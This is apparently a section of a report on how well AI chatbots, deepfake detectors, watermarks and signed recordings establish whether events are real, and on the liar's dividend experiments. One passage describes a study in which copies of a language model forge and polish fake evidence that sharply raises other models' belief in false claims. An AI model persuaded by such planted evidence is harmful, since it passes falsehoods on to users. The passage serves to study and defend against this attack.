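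| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Nearly 36% of answers about elections had a factual error |
| NPR | Mid-July 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude | Debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time |

The 45 percent in the EBU and BBC study overstates how often the chatbots were wrong about events, because poor sourcing was the most common problem. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for readers, and they had asked the chatbots to use the broadcasters' own articles where possible. The differences between questions are more informative. The chatbots did worst when the facts had been changing quickly. Leaving sourcing aside, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026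 World Cup.

NPR's test doesn't measure how often chatbots deny real events. It asked two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread, so a chatbot that answered "that didn't happen" to everything would have done very well. This is a serious gap, because people often ask about true claims. Wack and Warren found that when Grok gave a true or false verdict on a post, it called the post true 51.4 percent of the time. A Perplexity model agreed with more than 80 percent of a sample of Grok's verdicts, but both systems search the same web, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

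The missing figure greatly affects how much a user can trust a denial. Suppose a chatbot denies 75 percent of false events, and the user starts with even odds that an event is false. If the chatbot also denies 10 percent of real events, its denial raises the chance that the event is false to 88 percent. If it denies 40 percent of real events, the chance rises to only 65 percent.

NPR found that chatbots let a false story go unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, which is the alternative most people have. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than either. Chatbots can also find sources in languages the user can't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that in some cases the only existing rebuttal of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the AI tool found and summarised it for him.

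A chatbot's answer depends on which sources it finds and how it treats them. When NPR's partners asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. In a NewsGuard audit, Copilot answered a similar question by citing an article from a network of fake news sites.

These audits don't clearly show whether newer models are better. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in mid-2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of NewsGuard's prompts that led chatbots to repeat a false claim rose from 18 to 35 percent. Part of that rise came from chatbots no longer declining to answer, as they had for 31 percent of prompts in August 2024. Among the prompts they did answer, the share rose from about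 26 to 35 percent. NPR's result from July 2026 looks better, especially since NPR counted muddled answers as failures, but it used different questions.

Google told Full Fact that the trial had used out-of-date models, and that the current Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Full Fact's articles were already online when Google ran its retest, and several wrong answers in the trial had become right once those articles appeared. The retest shows that Gemini can find a published fact check, but not that it could have judged the claims without one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model in the trial, kept describing genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated even after Full Fact published its article.

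### What if the evidence is fabricated?

A chatbot that searches the web may find articles that someone planted there. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to such material. They had GPT-4.1 turn genuine news articles into 4,800 false claims, some blatant and some subtly distorted. One copy of the same model then drafted evidence for each claim, such as invented expert statements or leaked reports. A second copy looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts.

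The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-5, to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average of 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with fabricated evidence that had been polished over three rounds. With fabricated evidence from an older method that lacked this polishing, the average was 1.72. For the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, polished evidence raised the average from 2.39 to 4.07. GPT-5 was better at rejecting false claims presented without evidence, but polished evidence raised its average more, by 1.97 points compared with 1.68.

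Across all the models, belief in false claims rose by an average of 93 percent. This doesn't mean that the models were unusually gullible, because human experts also found 89.5 percent of the evidence credible. The researchers had asked the models to judge each claim in light of the evidence supplied, and a person who read the same material and had no other source might well have been persuaded. The models erred by relying on several documents that all came from the same forger, but nothing in the documents revealed their common source.

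In 29 percent of cases, the change also led the models to switch from a cautious recommendation, such as waiting for confirmation, to a riskier one, such as acting immediately.

Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model consider why someone might have produced the evidence, then warn the model judging the claim. A newsroom that wanted to use such a warning would also need to test it on true claims. Iran had an obvious motive to publicise the graves at Minab, so a system that gave too much weight to motive could dismiss a genuine photograph of them.

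## Can detectors, watermarks and signed recordings settle the matter?

A chatbot that checks a claim relies mostly on what other people have written about it, while other tools examine the file itself. An AI detector looks for traces that a generator accidentally left in a picture or video. A watermark is a signal that the generator's maker deliberately hid there. A signed recording carries a record of its origin that a camera or editing program attached. These tools can show how much weight a clip deserves, but proving that a file is fake doesn't prove that the event didn't happen. Maduro's capture was real, for example, even though there were fake pictures of it.

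### What is a detector's flag worth?

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of real clips. A newsroom runs it on 10,000 clips, of which 1 percent are fake. The detector flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real clips, so only about 15 percent of the flagged clips are fake. Nearly all the clips it passes are real, but 99 percent of all the clips were real to begin with.

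If half the clips are fake, the same detector flags 4,500 fakes and 250 real clips, so about 95 percent of the clips it flags are fake. It passes 500 fakes and 4,750 real clips, so about 90 percent of the clips it passes are real.

The two cases differ only in their starting odds. In both, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 18, and a pass multiplies the odds that it is real by 9.5. A newsroom therefore can't tell from a detector's accuracy alone how often its flags will be right. It also needs to estimate what share of the clips it checks are fake. That share may be far higher than on the platform the clips came from, because people mostly send in clips that already look suspicious.

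### Detectors on reposted video

Real detectors do much worse than this on video that has circulated online. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 openly released detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70 percent of them synthetic or altered with AI. They first put every video through one to 20 rounds of simulated compression, with settings measured on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. When they set each detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of real videos, none caught more than 15 percent of the fakes.

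Many detectors rely on faint, fine-grained patterns that generators leave in the pixels. Compression removes these patterns and leaves its own marks on both real and fake videos. Before compression, a detector called WaveRep rated a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real video 93 percent of the time. After five rounds of compression, this fell to close to 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. D3, a detector that measures how a video changes from frame to frame, was barely affected by compression, but it scored only about 69 percent beforehand.

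Ordinary camera faults can cause the opposite error, in which a detector flags a real video as fake. D3's rate of such errors was 39 percentage points higher for videos with faults such as repeated refocusing or grain in low light. Two other detectors, built on AI models that process both pictures and language, missed more fakes when the videos showed war, crime, disasters or security camera footage. One caught these fakes only about a third as often as it caught others. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality and chaotic motion that viewers expect of such scenes.

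For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made fakes by animating the first frame of real crisis footage, much as somebody animated an old photograph of the gate at Evin prison. Five set-ups of models trained specifically to detect AI video caught an average of 46 percent of the fakes. That average fell to 1.4 percent after the fakes went through a simulation of sharing on social media.

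Both studies simulated sharing rather than collecting clips that had circulated, and commercial detectors may do better than the ones they tested. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) found that a commercial detector from Hive caught 168 of 200 AI-generated images from X and flagged none of 200 real photographs. But these were still images, and Hive had apparently trained its detector on pictures from the same generator. The real photographs came from Flickr and were at least 12 years old, so they may have been easier to tell from new AI pictures than recent phone photographs would be.

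### People and AI models as judges

In disputes over damaged goods or insurance claims, the evidence is often a single photograph. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of subjects such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six generators each make a counterpart to every photograph. They showed a sample to 136 people without forensic training and the whole set to four general-purpose AI models from late 2025.

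The people were right 64.8 percent of the time. On pictures from the two strongest generators, their results were indistinguishable from guessing. They also called 51 percent of the real receipts fake, often because of creases and warping that are normal in thermal paper. The AI models never called a real photograph fake, but they missed 56 percent of the fakes on average, and 94 percent of those from the generator hardest for them. Three specialised detectors caught between 0 and 9 percent.

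The table compares some of these results with the invented detector above. For the judges that flagged none of 200 real pictures, it uses an error rate of 1.8 percent, which Ali calculates is the highest rate consistent with that result.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged | A flag multiplies the odds of "fake" by | A pass multiplies the odds of "real" by | Chance a passed item is real, if half are fake |
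| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented detector | 90% | 5% | 18 | 9.5 | 90% |
| WaveRep, in Liu and colleagues | 14% | 1% | 14 | 1.2 | 54% |
| D3 at its usual setting, in Liu and colleagues | 74% | 44% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Untrained people, in Tan and colleagues | 65% | 36% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 65% |
| Average of four AI models, in Tan and colleagues | 44% | 0 of 200 | at least 24 | 1.8 | 64% |
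| Hive, in Ali | 84% | 0 of 200 | at least 46 | 6.1 | 86% |

A flag from WaveRep is nearly as informative as one from the invented detector, but a pass is almost no evidence that a picture is real, because WaveRep misses about 86 percent of the fakes. When GPT-5.1 judged a picture to be real, it nearly always gave a generic reason, such as seeing no AI artefacts. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models were highly confident it was real, but one person rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food like that.

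Asking several AI models for a second opinion helps less than it seems to. All four models missed the same 39 percent of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected if their errors had been independent. People's errors overlapped much less with the models' errors, so adding a human judge is more useful than adding a fifth model. Still, most people and most models were both wrong on 15 percent of the images.

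Detectors that work in different ways can be more useful together. Ali ran four detectors and a watermark check on the same 400 pictures. Flagging a picture as fake after one positive result caught 98 percent of the fakes but also flagged 28 percent of the real photographs. Requiring two positive results lowered these figures to 91.5 and 2 percent. In a collection where 1 percent of pictures are fake, requiring two positives would raise the share of correct flags from about 3 percent to 32 percent, so most flags would still be wrong.

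Better detectors can't remove the problem entirely. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) points out that a capable enough generator could reproduce an authentic picture exactly. Telling the two apart would then require information about where the file came from, because their pixels would be identical.

### How SynthID marks a picture

Google's SynthID puts a watermark in the image itself, as *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes. After a generator has made an image, a second neural network, the encoder, slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see. Another network, the decoder, can later look for the pattern without the original image. The pattern can also carry a short message about the image's origin. Because the encoder works on finished images, other companies can add it to their own generators.

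Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* offers a detector that anyone can use to check files from Google and partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to a summary on daily.dev. That month, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID to its images and introducing a public page where people can check a file. In July it extended both the watermark and the page to audio.

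A detected mark is strong evidence that AI made or edited the file. Gowal and colleagues tested a version for outside partners, with the decoder set to wrongly find a mark in only 1 of every 1,000 unmarked images. Suppose 1 percent of pictures carry a mark, and the decoder can still read 80 percent of those marks after people share the pictures (both figures are invented). About 89 percent of its positive results would then be right, compared with 15 percent for the invented detector. When Ali tested OpenAI's checking page on 200 real photographs, it found no marks.

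A missing mark shows little about how an image was made. Ali found marks in only 36 of 200 images that people on X had apparently made with OpenAI's new generator. No images posted before 25 April 2026, four days after the generator's release, had detectable marks, and the page detected none in 19 of the 55 posted from that day on. Some people may have posted older images, and OpenAI may have introduced the marks gradually, so the share of images with marks is probably higher now. But OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that a "not detected" result doesn't show that a person made the content, or even that OpenAI's tools didn't make it. The file may predate the marks, or editing may have damaged them, and the page doesn't look for signs of other companies' generators.

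If 60 percent of fakes came from generators that add marks, and the decoder could still read 80 percent of those marks, a missing mark would multiply the odds that a picture is real by 1.9. If the forger might be a careful one, a missing mark would be almost no evidence that the picture is real. Tan and colleagues point out that people can run open generators that add no mark on their own computers, or remove a mark by having another model slightly repaint the picture. Watermarks therefore mostly catch forgers who don't bother to avoid them. There are plenty of such forgers, and fact-checkers found the SynthID watermark in many of the fake pictures of Maduro's capture.

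Someone can also use a genuine watermark to discredit a real photograph. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe an attack in which someone makes a trivial change to a real picture with an AI tool. For example, someone who wanted to deny the deaths at Minab could use such a tool to erase one stone from the photograph of the graves. The new copy would carry a watermark, and a simple checker would report that AI had generated or modified it. This would be true of the copy but irrelevant to whether the graves were real. Young and colleagues recommend showing users a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed, which a watermark alone can't do.

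### What a camera can sign

Signed recordings can provide that history. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. People usually call the signed data content credentials, and the process works like this:

1. A camera records a picture and computes a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.
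2. The camera puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with details such as the device and the time, and signs the manifest with a secret key.
3. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a description of the changes and signs the new version.
4. A checking tool confirms that the signature is valid and that the signer is on a list of trusted ones. It then computes the file's hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest.

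If every check succeeds, the file hasn't changed since the last signature, and the signer made the claims in the manifest. Those claims could still be false, so Young and colleagues stress that valid provenance data doesn't prove the content is true.

Even so, signatures would help a great deal against recycled footage. People passed off video of Kyiv from 2022 as Tel Aviv in 2025, and a trustworthy signed date would have exposed the false caption. Ordinary date information in a photo file can't do this reliably because anyone can edit it. A signed picture from a fixed camera could also help refute a fabricated event. If it showed the Lancaster bridge intact after the supposed collapse, railway staff who trusted the camera could rule out the collapse.

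A camera's secret signing key is in the owner's hands, and someone who extracts it can sign a synthetic picture as a camera recording. A company that signs files in its own data centre can guard its key more closely. Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* concludes that conventional offline cameras can't provide high-confidence results unless their makers build in a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware for keys and signing. Newer versions of the standard let certificates indicate how secure the device is, but this will only help people if checking tools display it clearly.

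A secure camera can also sign a staged scene. Eugène Appert hired actors for his fake pictures of killings by the Paris Commune. A secure camera would have correctly certified that the actors stood in front of it, but the signature would not have been evidence that they were killing anyone. Somebody can also get a fake image signed by using a secure camera to photograph it on a high-quality screen or print.

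Many signed files lose their manifests before anyone checks them. Ali notes that X removes C2PA data when people upload pictures, and WhatsApp strips metadata by default. A watermark can point to a copy of the manifest in a database. But if the platform has recompressed the picture, its hash will no longer match, and Young and colleagues would not count the result as high-confidence.

Coverage should improve. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon already support the standard. From January 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to keep and display certain provenance data, as far as technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new recording devices for sale in the state must let users attach such data.

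### When a missing signature looks suspicious

Most recordings have no signature today, so its absence is very weak evidence of anything. This would change if nearly all genuine recordings had one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model the change for political recordings. They assume that forgers can't produce a valid signature, and calculate the chance that a recording is genuine if it has no signature but has passed a detector:

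(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) / [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

Here π is the share of recordings that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that are signed, s is the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, not the fabrication rate.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 recordings are synthetic, and a detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If no recordings are signed, the detector passes 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes, so a recording that passes is genuine 96 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the genuine recordings are signed, only 70 genuine recordings are unsigned, and the detector passes about 67 of them along with the same 30 fakes. An unsigned recording that passes is then genuine only 69 percent of the time.

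The detector in this example is far better than the ones Liu and colleagues tested. With WaveRep's figures of 14 percent and 1 percent, an unsigned recording that passes has a 73 percent chance of being genuine if nobody signs, and a 21 percent chance if 90 percent of genuine recordings are signed.

Darapaneni and colleagues think provenance is supposed to create this suspicion of unsigned recordings, because it gives people a reason to sign. They imagine a situation where the only unsigned recordings are "the ones nobody vouches for". That may be reasonable for a political party's own videos, since a campaign can buy suitable cameras and wants people to know who made the recording.

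It is much less reasonable to expect a signed recording from a witness to a killing. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* warns that a signature can expose its creator to retaliation, coercion or tracking. An Iranian who filmed the shootings of January 2026 had good reason not to carry a file that could be traced to a person or phone. Other witnesses have old phones that can't sign recordings, or can only send footage through an app that strips the signature. Microsoft's researchers are working on ways to sign under a pseudonym or anonymously, but these won't help someone whose phone can't sign.

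The formula can allow for this if c is based on the people who could have made the recording. Suppose that 90 percent of genuine recordings worldwide are signed, but only 5 percent of those by protesters under a violent government are. With the better detector and the same 30 percent share of synthetic recordings, an unsigned protest video that passes is genuine about 95 percent of the time. Using the worldwide figure would give 69 percent. This is the same mistake as interpreting silence about a remote valley as if newspapers covered it as well as the capital.

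Platforms could easily encourage that mistake by putting a reassuring label on signed recordings and leaving the rest unlabelled. Young and colleagues expect that viewers may become more sceptical of unsigned material as signatures spread, and mention that recordings of human rights abuses may need other evidence. The government accused of the killings could sign all its own footage.

### Can cryptography prove an absence?

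A digital timestamp can prove that a file existed by a certain time, provided the timestamping service was honest and its signing key secure. The owner computes the file's hash and sends it to the service, which adds the time and signs the result. The owner can keep the file private, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. Later, anyone who has the file can compute the hash again and confirm that it matches the signed one.

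A clip's date can prove its caption false when the clip is older than the event it supposedly shows. The video of Maduro leaving an aircraft, for example, was online before he landed. A timestamp would make such a date hard to dispute. A timestamp can also protect a genuine record against a later accusation. If a satellite company had timestamped its March 2022 images of Bucha when it took them, nobody could plausibly claim that it had made them up in April, after Russia denied the killings.

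A timestamp doesn't prove that a file is new or genuine, since people can timestamp an old video or a fake. To show that a recording was made after a certain time, its maker has to include something nobody could have predicted before then, such as a random number that a public service has just published. But somebody could use AI to add the number to an old video, unless a secure camera included the number in the signed data.

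Cryptography can also prove that something is absent from a list. Suppose a prison keeps a register of deaths in order of prisoner number. Its operator computes a hash for each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole register, and publishes that hash. Changing, adding or removing any entry would change this hash, so the operator can't quietly alter the register afterwards.

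The operator can show that prisoner 4,118 is not in the register by revealing the entries for 4,117 and 4,119, along with the few hashes needed to confirm that they are adjacent. If the whole list is in order, an entry for 4,118 could only be between them. Someone independent has to check the order, and everyone has to see the same published hash, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show different registers to different people. With these safeguards, this proof of absence is about as certain as anything in this subject.

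It proves only that nobody entered the death in that version of the register. Whether the prisoner is alive depends on how reliably the prison records deaths, which hashes can't establish. Suppose, again with invented figures, that guards record 60 percent of deaths and officials later erase half of those entries from an ordinary ledger. The ledger then shows 30 percent of deaths, and a missing entry multiplies the odds that the prisoner is alive by 1.4. If nobody can alter the register, a missing entry multiplies them by 2.5. Stronger evidence would require getting the guards to record the other 40 percent, or finding a source they don't control, such as a family visit or a doctor from outside the prison.

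## Do people disbelieve real events because fakes exist?

Detectors and signatures can show how far to trust a recording, but viewers may trust a genuine one much less than it deserves. In January 2021 Donald Trump shared a video conceding the 2020 election, and some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) mention this case in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, along with another in which police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", and forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video.

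Worry about fakes is common. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) cites a 2019 survey in which 90 percent of Americans said that altered videos and images cause confusion. But people can worry about confusion in general and still believe a particular video, so researchers have turned to experiments.

### Five experiments on crying fake

Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive, mostly about race, gender or identity. The politicians were Democrats Jesse Jackson and John Murtha and Republicans Tim James and Todd Akin. The researchers chose people who were neither in office nor running for it, to avoid influencing real votes. Most participants read about the remark, but in two of the experiments about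 half watched a video of it.

Some participants then read a false denial the researchers had written for the politician. In one version, the politician appealed to uncertainty, saying "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". In the other, the politician appealed to loyal supporters and blamed opponents who would say anything to hurt them. Other participants saw no reply, and in one experiment some read an apology or a plain denial instead. Everyone then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

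The table gives the change in support in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary from person to person. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.1 small and one of 0.2 medium.

| How people learned of the scandal | Compared with | Appeal to uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, four experiments combined | Silence | +0.17 | +0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | Silence | no clear effect | no clear effect |
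| Video, November 2022 | Silence | no clear effect | +0.14 |
| Text, October 2021 | An apology | +0.10 | not tested |
| Text, October 2021 | A plain denial | no clear difference | not tested |

In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false denial. The denials even worked on people from the other party. Those that blamed opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the opposing one.

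Calling a story misinformation did not clearly work better for politicians than simply denying it. Much of the "liar's dividend", the benefit of calling a real story fake, may therefore come from just denying the story, which politicians did long before deepfakes.

The results for video are more reassuring, but the comparison with text isn't entirely fair. A politician facing a written report only had to call the story false, while one facing a video had to make the bigger claim that it was a deepfake. The exception in November 2022 is also hard to interpret. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in February 2021, but the survey also took place just after an election and used a different pool of people.

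All of this fieldwork ended before an ordinary user could type a description and get a convincing video. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, warns that the public may since have become more willing to question genuine footage. Schiff and colleagues suggest in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) that denials of video may work better as awareness of deepfakes grows. The weak effect on video is therefore a baseline for 2021 and 2022 and may no longer hold.

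In the second experiment, some participants read the denial and then a statement, supposedly from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, confirming that the politician had made the remark. *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”* reports that support for the politician then returned to about the level seen when the politician stayed silent. This is limited evidence for fact-checking, because the denial alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers also showed the fact-check to everyone in that group, but when they offered participants links about spotting fake news and deepfakes at the end, fewer than 2 percent clicked.

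### False denials outside the United States

A later experiment, *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), did find a liar’s dividend for video. It tested 182 people in Germany in early 2024, most of them students. Participants watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either a statement calling the video a deepfake or an apology, both invented by the researchers. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians were rated 4.4 and 4.1 after the deepfake claim, and about 3.0 each after the apology.

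This doesn't contradict the American result, because an apology, unlike silence, confirms the scandal. The gap in Germany therefore combines whatever the politicians gained by lying with whatever they lost by confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap came from participants becoming more inclined to think the video was fake.

Among people who read the apology, those who watched the first politician were unsure whether the video was real, even though the politician had supposedly admitted that it was. Asked whether somebody had technically manipulated it, they gave an average answer of 4.1, where 4 means undecided. The survey had just given them a definition of deepfakes, which may have made them suspicious.

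Denials can also come from someone who appears neutral. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people in the Netherlands a genuine video in which Frans Timmermans of the European Commission spoke about climate policy. Some then read a fake fact-check that either accused the video of inaccuracy or called it a deepfake. Both versions made people find the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. In a smaller pretest, average credibility fell from 4.4 to about 3.8 on a seven-point scale.

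Participants didn't find the fake fact-checks very credible either, rating them below 4 out of 7 on average. A denial can evidently do damage without convincing many people. But support for the climate policy didn't change, so people who doubted the video did not go on to reject Timmermans's proposal. Hameleers and Marquart submitted their paper in November 2022, so this experiment also predates today's generators.

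The best wartime evidence comes from Sudan, where Mohamed studied reactions on X. In July 2023, three months into the civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, though it was authentic. Of 105 well-liked comments on his post, 91 percent expressed distrust and 2 percent believed him. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce such a conversation, with its overlapping voices and inside jokes. One told him that he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. These comments are not a sample of the Sudanese public, since people who dislike a politician may be the most eager to reply to him. Their argument about AI's limits is also much weaker today.

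The rumour that the commander Hemedti had died was far more successful, and it led many people to doubt videos of him. Mohamed attributes its success largely to motivated reasoning, in which people accept what suits them. In a Sudanese survey about the rumour, a third of respondents said news of his death had made them happy.

Motive can't explain the Dutch result, though. The fake fact-check did the most damage among people who thought climate change was urgent, and they had the least reason to want the video discredited. Perhaps people judge a politician's denial by whether they like the politician, but tend to trust a fact-checker. If so, a forged fact-check could be more dangerous than a politician's denial, because it can lead even sympathetic viewers to disbelieve genuine evidence.

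### Do warnings make people too suspicious?

Viewers may also doubt genuine footage that no one has denied. *Deepfakes and disinformation* (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020) reports an early experiment with a fake video of Barack Obama, in which deepfakes were more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them. That uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. But lower trust in such news may be sensible, and it doesn't show that anyone rejected a true report.

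Ternovski and colleagues tested genuine video directly in two experiments in 2020. In the first, an actor playing a politician promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half of the 1,396 participants watched the genuine recording, and the rest watched a deepfake version. Some participants saw a warning, displayed above the clip, that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

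The warning made people more likely to call the video fake, whether it was real or fake. Among those who watched the deepfake, the share who called it a deepfake rose from 24 to 35 percent. But participants couldn't tell the two versions apart, with or without the warning. The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The warning again made viewers more likely to think the video was fake, and it changed their beliefs about Romney's position.

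A warning directly above a clip strongly suggests that something is wrong with that clip. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a warning label than of how years of news stories about deepfakes affect them.

Discernment is the ability to tell true items from false ones, whereas general scepticism means believing less of everything. When people can't tell real videos from fakes, a warning can only produce general scepticism, because it doesn't help them direct their doubt at the fakes. Some of that scepticism is justified, since convincing fakes also make genuine videos weaker evidence.

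A study can separate the two only if it includes true items. Suppose a training course has these effects (the figures are invented):

| | Before training | After training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False items that people believe | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| True items that people believe | 80% | 65% | −15 points |
| Gap between them (discernment) | 40 points | 35 points | −5 points |

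After the course, participants were worse at telling true from false. Their belief in false items fell by 10 points, so a study that tested only those items would have made the course look effective. Mohamed notes that critics have made a similar complaint about games that expose players to small doses of disinformation to build resistance, which may make players more sceptical in general without making them better judges.

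Warnings may not even protect people from the fakes. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), participants watched a deepfake and then answered questions about whether the person in it was guilty. Most relied on what the video showed, although the researchers had explicitly told them beforehand that it was fake. This included people who said they believed the warning. The researchers can't rule out that their framing of the task encouraged this.

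### Is rejecting the truth the larger problem?

Researchers such as Sacha Altay and Alberto Acerbi argue that false information makes up very little of what most people see. Hameleers and Marquart cite them and Hugo Mercier on this point.

The argument is mostly arithmetic. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 news items someone sees are false, and the person believes 40 percent of the false items and 80 percent of the true ones. They believe 20 false items and reject 190 true ones. Persuading them to reject every false item would correct 20 mistakes, but raising the share of true items they believe from 80 to 83 percent would correct 28. The training course in the table would prevent 5 false beliefs but make them reject more than 140 additional true items.

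There is some evidence that political bias also distorts judgements of real footage more than judgements of fakes. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a study by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger in which deepfakes convinced over 40 percent of a representative American sample that a scandal had occurred, about as many as fake headlines or audio did. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters* adds that partisanship affected how people judged authentic videos more than how they judged fakes.

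The arithmetic gives every mistake equal weight, but some do more harm than others. Ignoring a true report about a council meeting does little harm, while believing a false one about a bridge can stop trains. The result also depends on false items being rare, and the evidence for that comes from before anyone could generate them in seconds. In the first hours after an event like Maduro's capture, most of the pictures people see may be fake. The training course would reduce the total number of mistakes if more than 60 percent of the items were false, so the same scepticism could help people in those hours but mislead them at other times.

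### Are the effects smaller outside surveys?

Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may overstate the dividend. Participants read the denial immediately after reading about the scandal, and only the fact-checking experiment included a response to it. Outside a survey, many people who hear about a scandal never see the denial, and others see it days later alongside replies from journalists and opponents.

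Effects on opinion can also fade. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a two-country study in which the damage deepfakes did to politicians had largely disappeared within a week. The study tested fakes, not denials, but it is a reason to be cautious about any effect measured only once, minutes after the participant reads something. The Dutch experiment is better in this respect, though three days is still short.

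The true effects may also be larger than those measured. The American participants read one denial by a politician who had left office, whereas a sitting president can repeat a denial for months and have allies repeat it. Inattentive participants may have reduced the measured effects. In the four experiments on the survey platform Lucid, between 37 and 44 percent of participants passed both attention checks, and the effects were about as large or larger among those who did.

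Even when the average effect is small, the consequences can be serious. Schiff and colleagues mention a video that showed the president of Gabon in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup. A national survey might have found that the allegation changed few minds, even if the doubters included enough soldiers to attempt a coup.

### Doubting the video and doubting the event

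Hardly any of this research tests whether people come to believe that an event did not happen. The experiments measure support for a politician, trust in the media, or whether people find a video credible or think it was manipulated. None of these is a good substitute, because someone who wrongly calls the photograph of the Minab graves fake may still believe that missiles hit the school.

Schiff and colleagues came closest to testing this in their fifth experiment, when they asked participants whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Among people who saw no reply, 44 percent thought the politician had said them, compared with 36 percent of those who saw the appeal to uncertainty and 35 percent of those who saw the attack on opponents. But the share who thought the politician had not said them rose only from 25 percent to 29 and 28 percent. Most of the change was towards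 the middle of the scale, so the denials mainly created doubt. All participants had read about the remark, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened with video. Earlier experiments in the series used less precise questions about belief in the story and found no clear effect on that belief.

Polls sometimes ask about an event directly, as YouGov did after the shooting at the White House Correspondents' Dinner. But that poll can't show how many people would have called the shooting staged if AI-generated video didn't exist, and people called real attacks staged long before the technology existed.

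Researchers could get closer to an answer by showing participants authentic footage of a real but little-known event, such as a factory fire abroad, and telling half of them that the footage is AI-generated. They would ask separately whether the footage is genuine and whether the fire happened, offer "don't know" as an answer, and repeat the questions a few weeks later. Some participants would see footage of a fabricated fire, so that the researchers could measure how well people tell real events from fabricated ones.

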